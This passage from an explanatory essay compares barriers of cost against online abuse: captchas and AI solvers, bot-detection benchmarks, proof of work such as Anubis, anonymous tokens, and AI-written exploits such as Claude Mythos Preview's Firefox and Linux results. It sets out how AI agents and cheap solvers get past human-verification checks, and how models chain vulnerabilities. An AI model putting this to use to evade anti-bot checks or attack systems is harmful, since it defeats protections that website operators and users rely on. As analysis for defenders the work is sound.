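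It recognized 85.4 percent of pictures correctly across 16 kinds of object. It usually learned a new kind after one or two encounters, without anyone labelling images. In a simulated year, the captcha's operator altered the pictures every month to mislead the detector. The alterations could reduce the detector's accuracy to zero, but they didn't affect the general model, whose answers let the detector recover each time. A general model that was right only about 70 percent of the time worked as well for this as perfect labels.

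This result matters because redesign was the websites' best defence against solvers in 2010. If a solver can retrain itself from its own answers, a redesign means some extra computing and a few days of poorer results for the attacker. However, the year was simulated, and the operator in the simulation changed the pictures but not the type of puzzle.

hCaptcha (2026) still considers captchas very useful, partly because they increase attackers' costs and slow attacks down. The company sells captchas, but the claim is plausible for agents that cost cents or dollars per pass. It is weaker for attackers who use specialized solvers or hired people, because they pay a fraction of a cent.

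### Tests of something other than ability

Better vision alone would not get a program past every modern check. When Song and colleagues checked the agents' actions as well as their answers, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 98 to 10 percent on the slider and from 96.5 percent to zero on the tile puzzle. It could already find the right answers, but the added checks tested whether it had reached them through a permitted sequence of actions and, for some puzzles, whether its clicks looked too regular to be human.

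A risk score can go further and reject a visitor who has solved no puzzle and made no mistake. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five products that rely mostly on such scores, including Google's and Roundtable's own. The researchers used simple scripts, browser-control tools and AI agents to carry out five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or writing a product review. They tested each product on 150 sessions, all automated.

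The products detected between 33 and 87 percent of the sessions, and Roundtable's detected the most. A website that relied on the weakest product would let about two thirds of such visits through without a puzzle. Products that analysed behaviour as well as the device did better than those that relied mainly on the device and network.

Roundtable designed the test, chose the tasks and sells the winning product, so someone without a stake in the ranking needs to confirm it. A more basic problem is that the researchers tested no people, so a product that rejected every visitor would have scored 100 percent. Roundtable acknowledges this, and also that nobody in the test was actively trying to avoid detection.

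Many agents in the comparison refused to attempt captchas, and the researchers didn't press them to. The researchers counted hCaptcha as having detected a program whenever it showed a puzzle that the agent didn't complete, so a refusal counted the same as a failure. Yet most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried. When an agent scored low because it refused, its score depends on the rules set by the model's developer, and an abuser may choose a model with different rules.

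Checks on behaviour can also reject harmless visitors. If a person asks an AI agent to book one appointment or buy one ticket, a perfect detector of automation would block that agent just as it would block a reseller's program.

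## Barriers that test no ability: proof of work and device credentials

A website can also use barriers that don't depend on how well a visitor sees or reads. One kind makes every visitor's device do a small amount of computing. Another requires something that an abuser can't easily get in large numbers, such as a genuine phone or a credential that each person can get only once.

### A price paid in calculation

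The idea of requiring computation in exchange for access is older than the captcha. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that e-mail senders first solve a "moderately hard, but not intractable" puzzle for each message. (Naor later wrote the earliest known captcha proposal.) A few seconds of calculation per message hardly matter to someone who sends ten a day, but they add up for someone who sends a million. This kind of puzzle, called a proof of work, takes a computer a set amount of calculation to solve and is quick to check.

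One of their puzzles was to find a square root modulo a large prime number *p*, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. Finding the root takes roughly as many multiplications as *p* has binary digits, perhaps a thousand, while checking it takes one.

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, instead uses a hash, the kind of scrambled code that AltaVista's filter used to check answers. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a counter together. Nobody can predict the hash of a new input, so the computer has to keep changing the counter until the hash begins with *d* zero bits. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2*ᵈ*, so a solution takes 2*ᵈ* attempts on average, but the recipient can check it with a single hash, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. Including the address and the time stops a spammer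 from using one solution for many recipients or saving it for later.

If *d* is 20, for example, a solution takes about a million attempts. A phone that makes a million attempts a second needs about one second, and a graphics chip that makes ten billion needs about 0.1 millisecond. To keep the chip busy for most of a second, the designer would have to set *d* to 33, and the phone would then need almost two and a half hours.

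Unlike captchas, proof of work has an adjustable difficulty, because each extra zero bit required doubles the average work. But it doubles the work for everyone, and people with the slowest computers wait longest. In the early 2000s, researchers therefore designed puzzles that depend on reading large amounts of memory, since memory speeds vary less between computers than processor speeds do. Dwork and two colleagues reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to a factor of four.

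### Can any price stop spam?

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be if every e-mail needed one. They used estimates of the world's e-mail traffic to calculate that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day. This figure excluded mailing lists, which they assumed recipients would exempt from the puzzle because a list can't solve one for every subscriber.

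They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and the spammer wanted to earn another $1 from it. At the going rate of 0.005 cent per message, the spammer had to send 40,000 messages a day from each computer, so a puzzle that took just over 2.2 seconds to solve would make the business unattractive.

But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cent per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. About 0.003 percent of spam messages led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cent per message would spend $33.33 per sale. Some advertisers could afford this, since selling a mobile phone contract brought in about $85. At that price a spammer needs to send only 2,000 messages a day to earn $2, so the puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds per message.

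Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who hijack other people's computers with viruses. These spammers don't pay for the machines or the electricity, so only the number of machines limits them. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million machines and a target of one spam message for every 100 legitimate ones. To meet that target, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

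To see whom these limits would affect, they examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
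| Honest customers over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The margin in the first column would be 33, but Laurie and Clayton divided it by four because spammers would buy the fastest machines. The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on their computers shortly before sending their mail, while a spammer's machines can calculate all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle on every message was not viable, since they wanted a margin of many orders of magnitude rather than 4 or 8.

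The first column is the weaker half of their argument. A business that needs to send more than 2,000 messages a day could add computers at $1 a day each, or 0.05 cent per message, which an online shop could easily afford for an order confirmation. The second column is harder to rebut, because honest senders would have to pay for computing that spammers steal. At 346 seconds per puzzle, even an average computer would spend nearly six hours a day on its 60 messages. John Levine wrote at CircleID that Dwork also agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

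### Charging strangers more

After seeing the paper early, Back had objected that senders might do proof of work only for their first message to a new recipient. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the paper was about pure proof of work, and that such additions might change the result but also made the system much more complicated.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed one such addition, which was to make the amount of work depend on the sender's reputation, using the kind of records that mail providers already kept. Levine explained that this might help because most computers on the internet send no mail, and when one suddenly starts, there is a more than 95 percent chance that it is sending spam.

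Suppose a computer with a good record has to work for one second per message and an unknown one for 346 seconds. The average honest sender then needs only a minute of calculation a day, while a hijacked machine that has never sent mail is still limited to 250 messages a day. This removes most of the conflict that Laurie and Clayton found. But an honest newcomer has to wait almost six minutes per message, and a hijacked machine whose owner regularly sends mail starts with the owner's good record.

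The puzzle's contribution is also less clear in this scheme, since a provider with reliable records could refuse mail from bad senders. The puzzle is most useful when the provider has too little record of a sender to justify refusing its mail. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen similarly proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that an ordinary spam filter flagged as suspicious. Proof of work never became a common defence against spam.

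### Anubis and the scrapers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. The developer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis after Amazon's scraper overloaded a server where Iaso stored code. Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reports that Anubis was downloaded nearly 200,000 times after its release that January. Its users included UNESCO and the open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg.

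Anubis stands between a website and its visitors, and works like this:

1. A new visitor receives a short page with a random string of characters and a small JavaScript program.
2. The visitor's browser runs the program, which adds different numbers to the string until the hash begins with enough zeros. The default is four zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each digit stands for four bits, so *d* is 16 and a solution takes about 65,500 attempts.
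3. The server checks the solution and gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets it in without a new puzzle for seven days.

In March 2025 an administrator at GNOME reported that only about 3.2 percent of requests had passed, according to Slashdot. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Iaso said that most scrapers got stuck on the first page because they didn't run JavaScript. They would have got stuck at any difficulty, so the price of computing had little to do with the result. Iaso had originally thought that the calculation itself provided the security, but later concluded that any barrier at all makes crude scrapers give up.

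More capable scrapers soon solved the puzzles. Kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system, had adopted proof of work. Its administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, disliked it but considered alternatives such as dependence on one supplier worse. In August 2026 Ryabitsev reported that scrapers were solving puzzles at difficulty 5, which means five hexadecimal zeros, or 20 bits. Anubis and some analysis of the requests together removed about 45 percent of the traffic, but roughly 7 million requests a day still seemed to come from scrapers.

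Anubis does better in a count that covers only pages showing individual changes to the code. Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports about 6 million requests a day for these pages, of which Anubis blocked two thirds. The rest still kept 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores busy. This is consistent with It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, which reports that producing all 1.48 million such pages for the main code collection takes 280 hours of processor time, or about 0.7 second per page. At that rate, the 2 million unblocked requests a day would occupy about 16 cores.

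The scrapers could have downloaded the same collection in one piece, which takes the server only 200 seconds of processor time. They evidently don't look for the most efficient method, so a little extra work may not change their behaviour much. GNOME, one of the early users, later added a commercial service from Fastly, according to Phoronix's *GNOME Infrastructure Now Battling Bots & AI Scrapers Using Fastly*.

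### What the puzzle costs a scraper

In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated what it would cost to solve the puzzles set by the software of the same name. He used the number of people who had marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub, 11,508, as a stand-in for the number of websites running it. A computer from the free tier of Google's cloud service could compute about 2²¹ hashes a second, enough to solve 32 puzzles at the default difficulty. It would therefore need about six minutes to earn a week's access to all those websites. Ormandy thought the bill would stay below one cent a month until several million websites used Anubis.

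If a computer costs 8 cents an hour, as assumed earlier, solving one puzzle costs about 0.00007 cent, less than a thousandth of the price of the cheapest human captcha answer in 2010. Ormandy remarked that Anubis is the reverse of a captcha, since its problem is trivial for computers and impossible for people. Hackaday (2025) found the argument compelling and expected the puzzle to work only until AI companies added a few lines of code to solve it.

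The estimate assumes that a scraper needs one solution per website. A website operator who posts as Symbiote counted over a million requests from more than 500,000 network addresses, and another reader replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 solutions. Ryabitsev-Prime said that scrapers at kernel.org make three or four requests on average from each address before it disappears. Iaso pointed out that many scrapers don't save cookies and so face a new puzzle on every page.

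These corrections make the cost many times higher, but it is still small. Ormandy's computer would solve 500,000 default puzzles in a little over four hours, for about 35 cents. If all 6 million daily requests at kernel.org needed a fresh puzzle at difficulty 5, the scrapers would have to keep about 35 such computers running, at $67 a day. That is a real expense for a hobbyist but not for an AI company. A graphics chip that makes ten billion attempts a second would solve the whole day's puzzles in about ten minutes.

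The website can't keep raising the difficulty until scraping becomes expensive, because visitors have to solve the same puzzles. A puzzle that cost the scraper 0.1 cent, the price of a captcha answer, would take 45 seconds on a visitor's computer as fast as the scraper's, and longer on an old phone. When kernel.org introduced Anubis, a reader advised against going above difficulty 5 because ordinary visitors would be unlikely to finish the puzzle.

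Even the present puzzles take up people's time. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, calculated that a million puzzles a day, at an assumed two seconds each, add up to about 23 years of waiting a year. Nobody knows the actual number of puzzles, so this shows only the scale. Other visitors can't get in at all. Ormandy started looking into Anubis because it blocked a program other than a desktop browser. For a while, Anubis also rejected some people with a Pixel 8 Pro phone. It divides the work by half the number of processor cores, and that phone has nine, so the answer sometimes came out as a fraction.

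Anubis's developers call the puzzle a "good enough" placeholder in the notice that Anubis shows to visitors, while they work on other ways to recognize automated browsers. With those in place, ordinary visitors would rarely see a puzzle.

In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (2026), Iaso announced an optional version of Anubis's puzzle that uses Argon2id, a function that needs a lot of memory for every attempt. If an attempt takes 64 megabytes, for example, a graphics card with 16 gigabytes can run at most 256 attempts at once, however many cores it has. This removes much of the advantage of graphics chips, just as the memory-based puzzles of the early 2000s were meant to reduce the advantage of fast processors. It doesn't help against scrapers that run on ordinary computers, hijacked or not.

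Website owners can reserve the new puzzle for visitors who look moderately suspicious. This is similar to Liu and Camp's proposal, but it uses signs of automation instead of a sender's reputation. The new version relies on WebAssembly, which lets browsers run fast programs. Some people switch WebAssembly off, and Iaso, in *I hate compilers* (2026), didn't want to lock them out, so had to find a way to accommodate them.

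### Proving something without saying who you are

Computing power is cheap and easy to rent, so a website may prefer to ask for something scarcer. The visitor could show an identity card, but the website would then know who was reading which page. An anonymous token avoids this. An organization called the issuer checks the visitor and signs a token, which the website accepts without learning whose it is.

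Privacy Guides (2025) explains the idea with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a slip inside that the issuer never sees. The user later takes out the slip and shows it elsewhere.

A common mathematical version is the RSA blind signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *k*, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *k* gives the original number back, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The steps are:

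1. The user's browser picks a random token *m* and a second random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *rᵉ*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *k* and returns the result, which equals *mᵏ* × *r*.
3. The browser divides by *r*. What remains, *mᵏ*, is the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. The browser later gives *m* and *mᵏ* to another website, which raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

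With the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *k* = 7, a browser that picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2 calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the power *k* and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides this by *r* to get 14. The website checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't link the two visits, because a different *r* could have produced the same 7 from another token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the token first. The website keeps a list of spent tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

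Since 2018, a system called Privacy Pass has let people use tokens instead of solving a new captcha on every website. This particularly helped users of Tor, a browser that hides their network address. A token proves only that the user passed the issuer's check. If that check is a captcha, an abuser can buy a token for the price of a captcha answer, or for a fraction of that price if one answer earns several tokens.

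### Vouching for a device or a person

The issuer can instead check the visitor's device. Many phones and computers contain a chip with a secret key that the owner can't easily extract. In device attestation, the chip uses this key to show that the device is genuine and runs approved software. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), by engineers at Google, Apple, Fastly and Cloudflare, described how a service could limit access this way without tracking anyone. Apple introduced such tokens on its devices in 2022.

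Attestation adds the price of a genuine phone to the cost of abuse, but it doesn't show who is using the phone, and a program can operate it. If an abuser uses a $100 phone for two years and gets 100 tokens a day, each token costs about 0.14 cent, roughly the cost of a captcha answer. At ten tokens a day, each costs 1.4 cents. The daily limit therefore matters as much as the chip, but a strict limit can also stop honest people who visit many websites.

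Google proposed a more direct check, Web Environment Integrity, which would have told websites about a visitor's browser, operating system and device. It abandoned the plan in 2023. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that users would have lost control both to the company that approves devices and systems and to the websites that decide which software to accept. If websites had admitted only approved browsers, hardly anyone could have launched a new browser. Mozilla considers the problems with Apple's tokens subtler.

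A personhood credential goes further and shows that its holder is a real person, without showing which one. An issuer might check a passport or meet the applicant, and give each person only one credential. The holder's software can then derive a different pseudonym for each website. Because the pseudonym stays the same on return visits, a website can limit each person to one account, but two websites can't link their pseudonyms to the same person. This would address a problem that Yahoo's Udi Manber described in 2002, that the company couldn't tell when many accounts came from one person.

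### The 2026 proposal

On June 22, 2026, the web security company Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the e-commerce company Shopify as partners. The announcement describes a protocol that lets both people and bots prove that their traffic is not malicious. Earlier that month, Cloudflare's chief executive had said that bots made up about 56 percent of internet traffic, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026).

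Under PACT, websites that have good reason to believe a user is a person could issue anonymous tokens to that user's browser. The browser could present them to other sites to show that a person is involved, or that an AI agent is acting for one. Someone's agent could then book an appointment without passing as human. PACT is still a design, as *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* notes, and the partners plan to submit it as a standard.

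The proposal also asks for private quotas and for rate limits that prevent people from sharing tokens, according to a passage quoted in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass*. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare had already drafted a token with such limits, in the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026). (The IETF develops technical standards for the internet, and ACT stands for "Anonymous Credit Tokens".)

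A credit token works somewhat like a prepaid card that the issuer replaces after every purchase. For example, a browser that spends one credit on a request hands in its token worth 100 credits and receives a new one worth 99, which nobody can link to the first. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists three advantages over simpler tokens. The issuer can set a separate rate limit for each session. A holder can make only one request at a time, because the next one needs the new token. The issuer can also cut off a holder who misbehaves by refusing to return the remaining credits, without knowing who the holder is.

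### Who is left out, and who rents a pass

The most obvious objection is that some legitimate visitors have no one to vouch for them. ai.rud.is (2026) lists security researchers, web archives, programs that measure the internet, Tor users and people with unusual browsers, and warns that a few large companies could end up deciding whom to trust. PACT's designers say the system should not exclude particular devices or browsers. But TechSpot points out that nobody has yet defined what counts as strong knowledge that someone is a person, and that the definition could still make it harder for some browsers to get tokens. A website could offer these visitors a different check, but abusers could use it too.

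A user's privacy depends on whether the token shows who issued it, as well as on the signature. If it does, and the issuer is a small bank with 5,000 customers, a website learns that the visitor is one of them. A few more such details can identify one person. PACT's designers therefore also want to hide which organization vouched for the user, but this would presumably make it harder for a website to notice that one careless issuer was handing tokens to abusers.

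People can also rent out their credentials, just as they sell captcha answers, and with even less effort because they don't have to type anything. If someone rents out a token allowance of 100 visits a day for $1 a month, each visit costs the abuser about 0.03 cent, less than a captcha answer. People are likely to collect tokens for abusers in bulk, according to ai.rud.is. Rate limits make this less profitable. Tying the tokens to attested hardware would be a stronger defence, but it would bring back the kind of control that led critics to oppose Google's plan in 2023.

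A limit of one account per person raises the cost of opening many accounts much more. A hired typist can help open tens of thousands of accounts a month on one website, but a person with a single credential can open only one. If credentials rented for $1 each, a million accounts would require a million willing people and cost $1 million, a thousand times what the captcha answers would cost at the lowest price of 2010. The limit does not stop an abuser who needs only a few accounts.

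Stolen credentials are a harder problem, for the reason Laurie and Clayton gave in 2004. A virus on a million phones could use the allowances of their honest owners, and the attacker would pay nothing per token. A quota limits what each phone contributes. An issuer can also withhold credits after abuse, but it can't tell a thief from the owner, so the owner loses access too.

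## When a barrier of cost holds and when it fails

An abuser can get past a captcha or a credential check by using a solver, hiring people or buying a credential, and will usually choose the cheapest. The barrier works only if that price is more than getting past is worth to the abuser. If a website accepts either a solved captcha or a token, the abuser pays the lower of the two prices, but if it requires both, the abuser pays their sum.

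Hired answers and rented credentials cost about the same every time. A solver costs a lot before its first pass and little afterwards. Let *F* be the cost of building it, *N* the number of passes it achieves before it stops working, *c* the cost of one attempt and *p* the success rate. Each pass then costs

*F*/*N* + *c*/*p*

Suppose a solver costs $10,000 to build, each attempt costs 0.0003 cent, and 30 percent of attempts succeed. The running cost is 0.001 cent per pass, a hundredth of the 0.1 cent that hired typists charge per answer. But spread over a million passes, the building cost adds a cent to each. The total cost per pass matches the typists' price only after about ten million passes. After a hundred million, it is 0.011 cent, about a ninth of their price.

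The 2004 rule for when a captcha is broken left out *F*. By that rule, this solver is worth using once it passes 0.3 percent of the time. It passes a hundred times as often as that, but still loses money for most of its first ten million passes.

Whether a lower price for solving captchas leads to more abuse depends on how much the abuser earns from each one solved. Suppose a comment on a small blog is worth 0.05 cent to a spammer. The spammer stays away when each answer costs 0.1 cent, but starts posting when it costs 0.011 cent. Medicine spammers and ticket resellers could already afford human typists, so a machine solver only increases their profit.

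### Why redesign worked for a while

When a website redesigns its captcha, the success rate of a solver written for the old images drops to nearly zero, and the attacker has to pay *F* again. Whether a solver is worth building therefore depends on how many passes it can achieve before the next redesign. A service that sells 200,000 answers a day needs about 50 days to reach ten million. If the website changes its images every 30 days, the solver gets only six million passes out of each design, at almost 0.17 cent each, and typists are cheaper. The barrier then holds even though the solver succeeds 3,000 times as often as the old limit of one success in 10,000 allowed.

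Careful website owners held off automatic solvers in roughly this way in 2010, because a redesign cost them less than it cost the attacker.

General solvers removed that advantage. The solver that Bursztein and colleagues described in 2014 needed fewer than 1,000 labelled images for a new design, which would cost about a dollar at 0.1 cent each. Suppose adapting such a solver costs $20, including computing and someone's time, and each pass then costs 0.02 cent, 20 times as much as with the custom solver. Its total cost falls below that of the typists after 25,000 passes, which the service reaches in three hours, and no website can redesign its captcha that often.

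A general AI model can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle with no building cost, but it costs much more to run. The table, which lists all prices in cents, uses a running cost of 1 cent per pass. That is a generous assumption, because the agents tested in 2025 cost dollars per solved puzzle.

| Passes before the design changes | Custom solver (*F* = $10,000) | Adapted general solver (*F* = $20) | General AI model (*F* = 0) | Hired people |
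|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 0.10 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 0.011 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.1 |

At these prices, the AI model always costs more than the typists, because its running cost alone is ten times what they charge. It is cheaper than the custom solver below about a million passes, so it could suit someone who needs only a few thousand and can't or won't hire people.

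A model can also write a custom solver instead of answering the puzzles itself, which is probably the greater danger for websites. If this cuts the cost of building the solver from $10,000 to $100, and running it still costs 0.001 cent per pass, the solver becomes cheaper than the typists after about 100,000 passes, or half a day. On the Bern researchers' rotating photograph, a short script was about 10,000 times as fast as a general model.

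### Costs that last

A barrier can keep working as attackers improve only if its operator can make it harder for them without making it equally hard for everyone else. The three kinds of barrier in the table differ greatly in how well they allow this.

| Change | Effect on honest users | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Local warp on characters raised from level 40 to 60 | From very accurate to poor | The 2005 network still reads more than 99.5% |
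| One more bit of proof of work | Twice the calculation | Twice the calculation |
| One more bit in a secret key | Almost none | Twice as many keys to try |

Captchas have the worst ratio, and they also lack the adjustable setting that the other two have.

The ratio becomes more important as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the operator of a proof-of-work puzzle has to double the work every two years to keep the attacker's bill constant. The attacker can rent the newest machines, but after six years a visitor still using the same phone has to do eight times the original calculation. Wages don't fall in the same way, so the price of answers from paid workers has stayed fairly stable since 2010 while the cost of running an automated solver has kept dropping.

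A barrier is also weaker when attackers can share their work. Once someone has written a solver, others can copy it, and if 1,000 spammers split the $10,000, each recovers their share after only about 10,000 passes. But a typed answer works for only one captcha, and a Hashcash solution for only one recipient and time. A barrier therefore lasts longer if attackers have to repeat most of the work for every pass. Attackers who used programs against text captchas did nearly all the work in building the first good solver, and each pass after that took very little.

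If a website can't make it more expensive to pass a captcha, it can sometimes make passing worth less. An e-mail provider does this by demanding a phone code before a spammer has earned back the money spent on passing. This doesn't work for tickets, because a reseller who passes once can sell the ticket at full value.

### Software defences that make attacks tedious

Makers of browsers and operating systems have also long relied on cost. Their programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an attacker make a computer do something it shouldn't. An exploit is a working attack that uses them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that nobody could find every vulnerability, so the industry aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a separate sandbox, so an attacker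 needs one vulnerability to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested how well such protections held up against a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, so these were not complete attacks on the browser. But if the two models had similar numbers of attempts at similar prices, the cost per exploit fell about 90-fold.

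Anthropic concluded that the industry might have to re-examine protections that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", since a model can work through many tedious steps quickly. It expected hard barriers to remain important, such as preventing programs from running code from memory they can write to, and loading the core of the operating system at a random place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where anything is.

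The line between the two kinds of barrier is not always clear. In the same tests, Mythos Preview got around random placement on Linux by using one vulnerability to find the location in memory and another to attack it. It chained two to four vulnerabilities in this way in nearly a dozen cases. Random placement is a hard barrier only for an attacker who cannot read memory, and a model that finds vulnerabilities easily will often find one that lets it do so.

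An attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, shows how badly people can overestimate the work an attack requires. The attacker needed one value out of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, but Mythos Preview found that the server gave out enough information to calculate it within a few guesses. Several standard protections also happened not to cover that part of the code. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert describe this as a general weakness of memory defences, which often fail when the assumptions behind them change.

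Layers of defence stopped one kind of attack. Mythos Preview found many vulnerabilities in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of them into a working exploit. It succeeded only in attacks that started from an ordinary account on the same computer.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with V8's own sandbox, one of the browser's defences, switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same software. In a second test, the optional protections were off and models had two hours for each of 898 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by the intended route, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The researchers expected exploit writing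 to need far less expertise and to become "increasingly commoditized".

A reader's comment at Schneier on Security (2026) describes a similar case outside Anthropic. Apple had spent five years building memory protections into its hardware and software to make such exploits prohibitively expensive. With help from Mythos Preview, a small team wrote a working exploit for an M5 Mac in less than a week. This is a second-hand account of one attack, and the team's expertise may have mattered as much as the model.

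Callahan (2026) suggests judging such protections more strictly, and criticizes a family of them for confusing "local success", which changes a measurement, with "global success", which meaningfully constrains an attacker. Captcha designers made a comparable mistake when they measured distortion against commercial reading software.

### Does the bigger budget win?

The cost per pass formula also applies to searching for vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD. The researchers pointed out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If one run in 1,000 finds this bug, the expected cost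 of finding it is the cost of all 1,000 runs. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was much lower.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a harder task that Britain's AI Security Institute gave the same model. The model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute thought would take people 20 hours. According to *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, at $12,500 per attempt. That is about $42,000 per success, though with only ten attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $19,000 to $190,000. A skilled human attacker charging $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for 20 hours. As with captchas, the general model removed the need for a specialist but was not yet the cheaper option.

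The same essay argued that security now worked like proof of work, because the models in the test kept making progress up to the largest budget allowed. On this view, defenders have to spend more on finding exploits in their own software than attackers will, and attackers' spending depends on the market value of an exploit.

The programmer who blogs as antirez replied that proof of work was the wrong analogy. Anyone who keeps hashing will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle. But a weak model will not find the 27-year-old mistake in the OpenBSD code, however long it runs, because it can't identify how three separate oversights combine. After a while, further runs only repeat the same ideas. On this view, better models and earlier access to them matter more than money.

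antirez argues that *p* in the formula can be zero, so that no budget is large enough. The two positions are compatible if spending helps only models that are able to find the flaw. The institute's results support the claim that spending helps capable models. antirez's trials with a small free model support the claim that it doesn't help incapable ones, though only for one mistake. antirez's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on a barrier of cost, because an attack may seem impossible at any price while every existing model fails, then cost $20,000 when the next model comes out, and the earlier failures would not have predicted that price.

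### Why software makers can do better than captcha designers

Software makers can run an attacker's tool on their own code and fix the vulnerabilities it finds, whereas a website can't make its captcha safe by running a solver on it. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview this way and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox. Its developers argued that defects are finite and that attackers had benefited because skilled people could find defects that machines couldn't. Finding one vulnerability could be worth months of human work to an attacker, while the defender had to find them all. If a machine can find everything a person can, the defender can search all of the code at low cost.

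Mozilla, which worked with Anthropic on this, is confident that defenders can win "decisively", but one round of repairs can't establish that. Repairs also take time. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities they had found were fully patched. A patch can even help attackers, because it reveals the mistake to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Mythos Preview selected 40 published Linux vulnerabilities that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half. Computers whose owners hadn't installed the patches would have been exposed. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a difficult transition.

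The security company TrustedSec objected to the attention that such exploits receive. It argued that attackers still get into most organizations through old, well-known routes rather than newly discovered vulnerabilities. This is consistent with attackers taking the cheapest way in. A 90-fold drop in the price of new exploits doesn't matter to a company that has left an old route open. It matters to organizations that have already closed the easy routes, though even for them the evidence was mixed in 2026. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

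### Cryptography and longer keys

Encryption also rests on cost. Anyone with enough time can read an encrypted message by trying every key. At a trillion keys a second, a 64-bit key lasts at most about seven months. A 128-bit key would take up to ten billion billion years, and using it is only slightly more work for the sender and recipient. If the price of computing halves every two years, adding one bit every two years cancels the effect, so the 64 extra bits offset 128 years of falling prices.

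This calculation assumes that the attacker has to try keys one by one. But most of the encryption that lets strangers communicate securely over the internet depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026). A longer key helps against faster computers, but a better method of solving the problem can make each extra bit add less security, or almost none.

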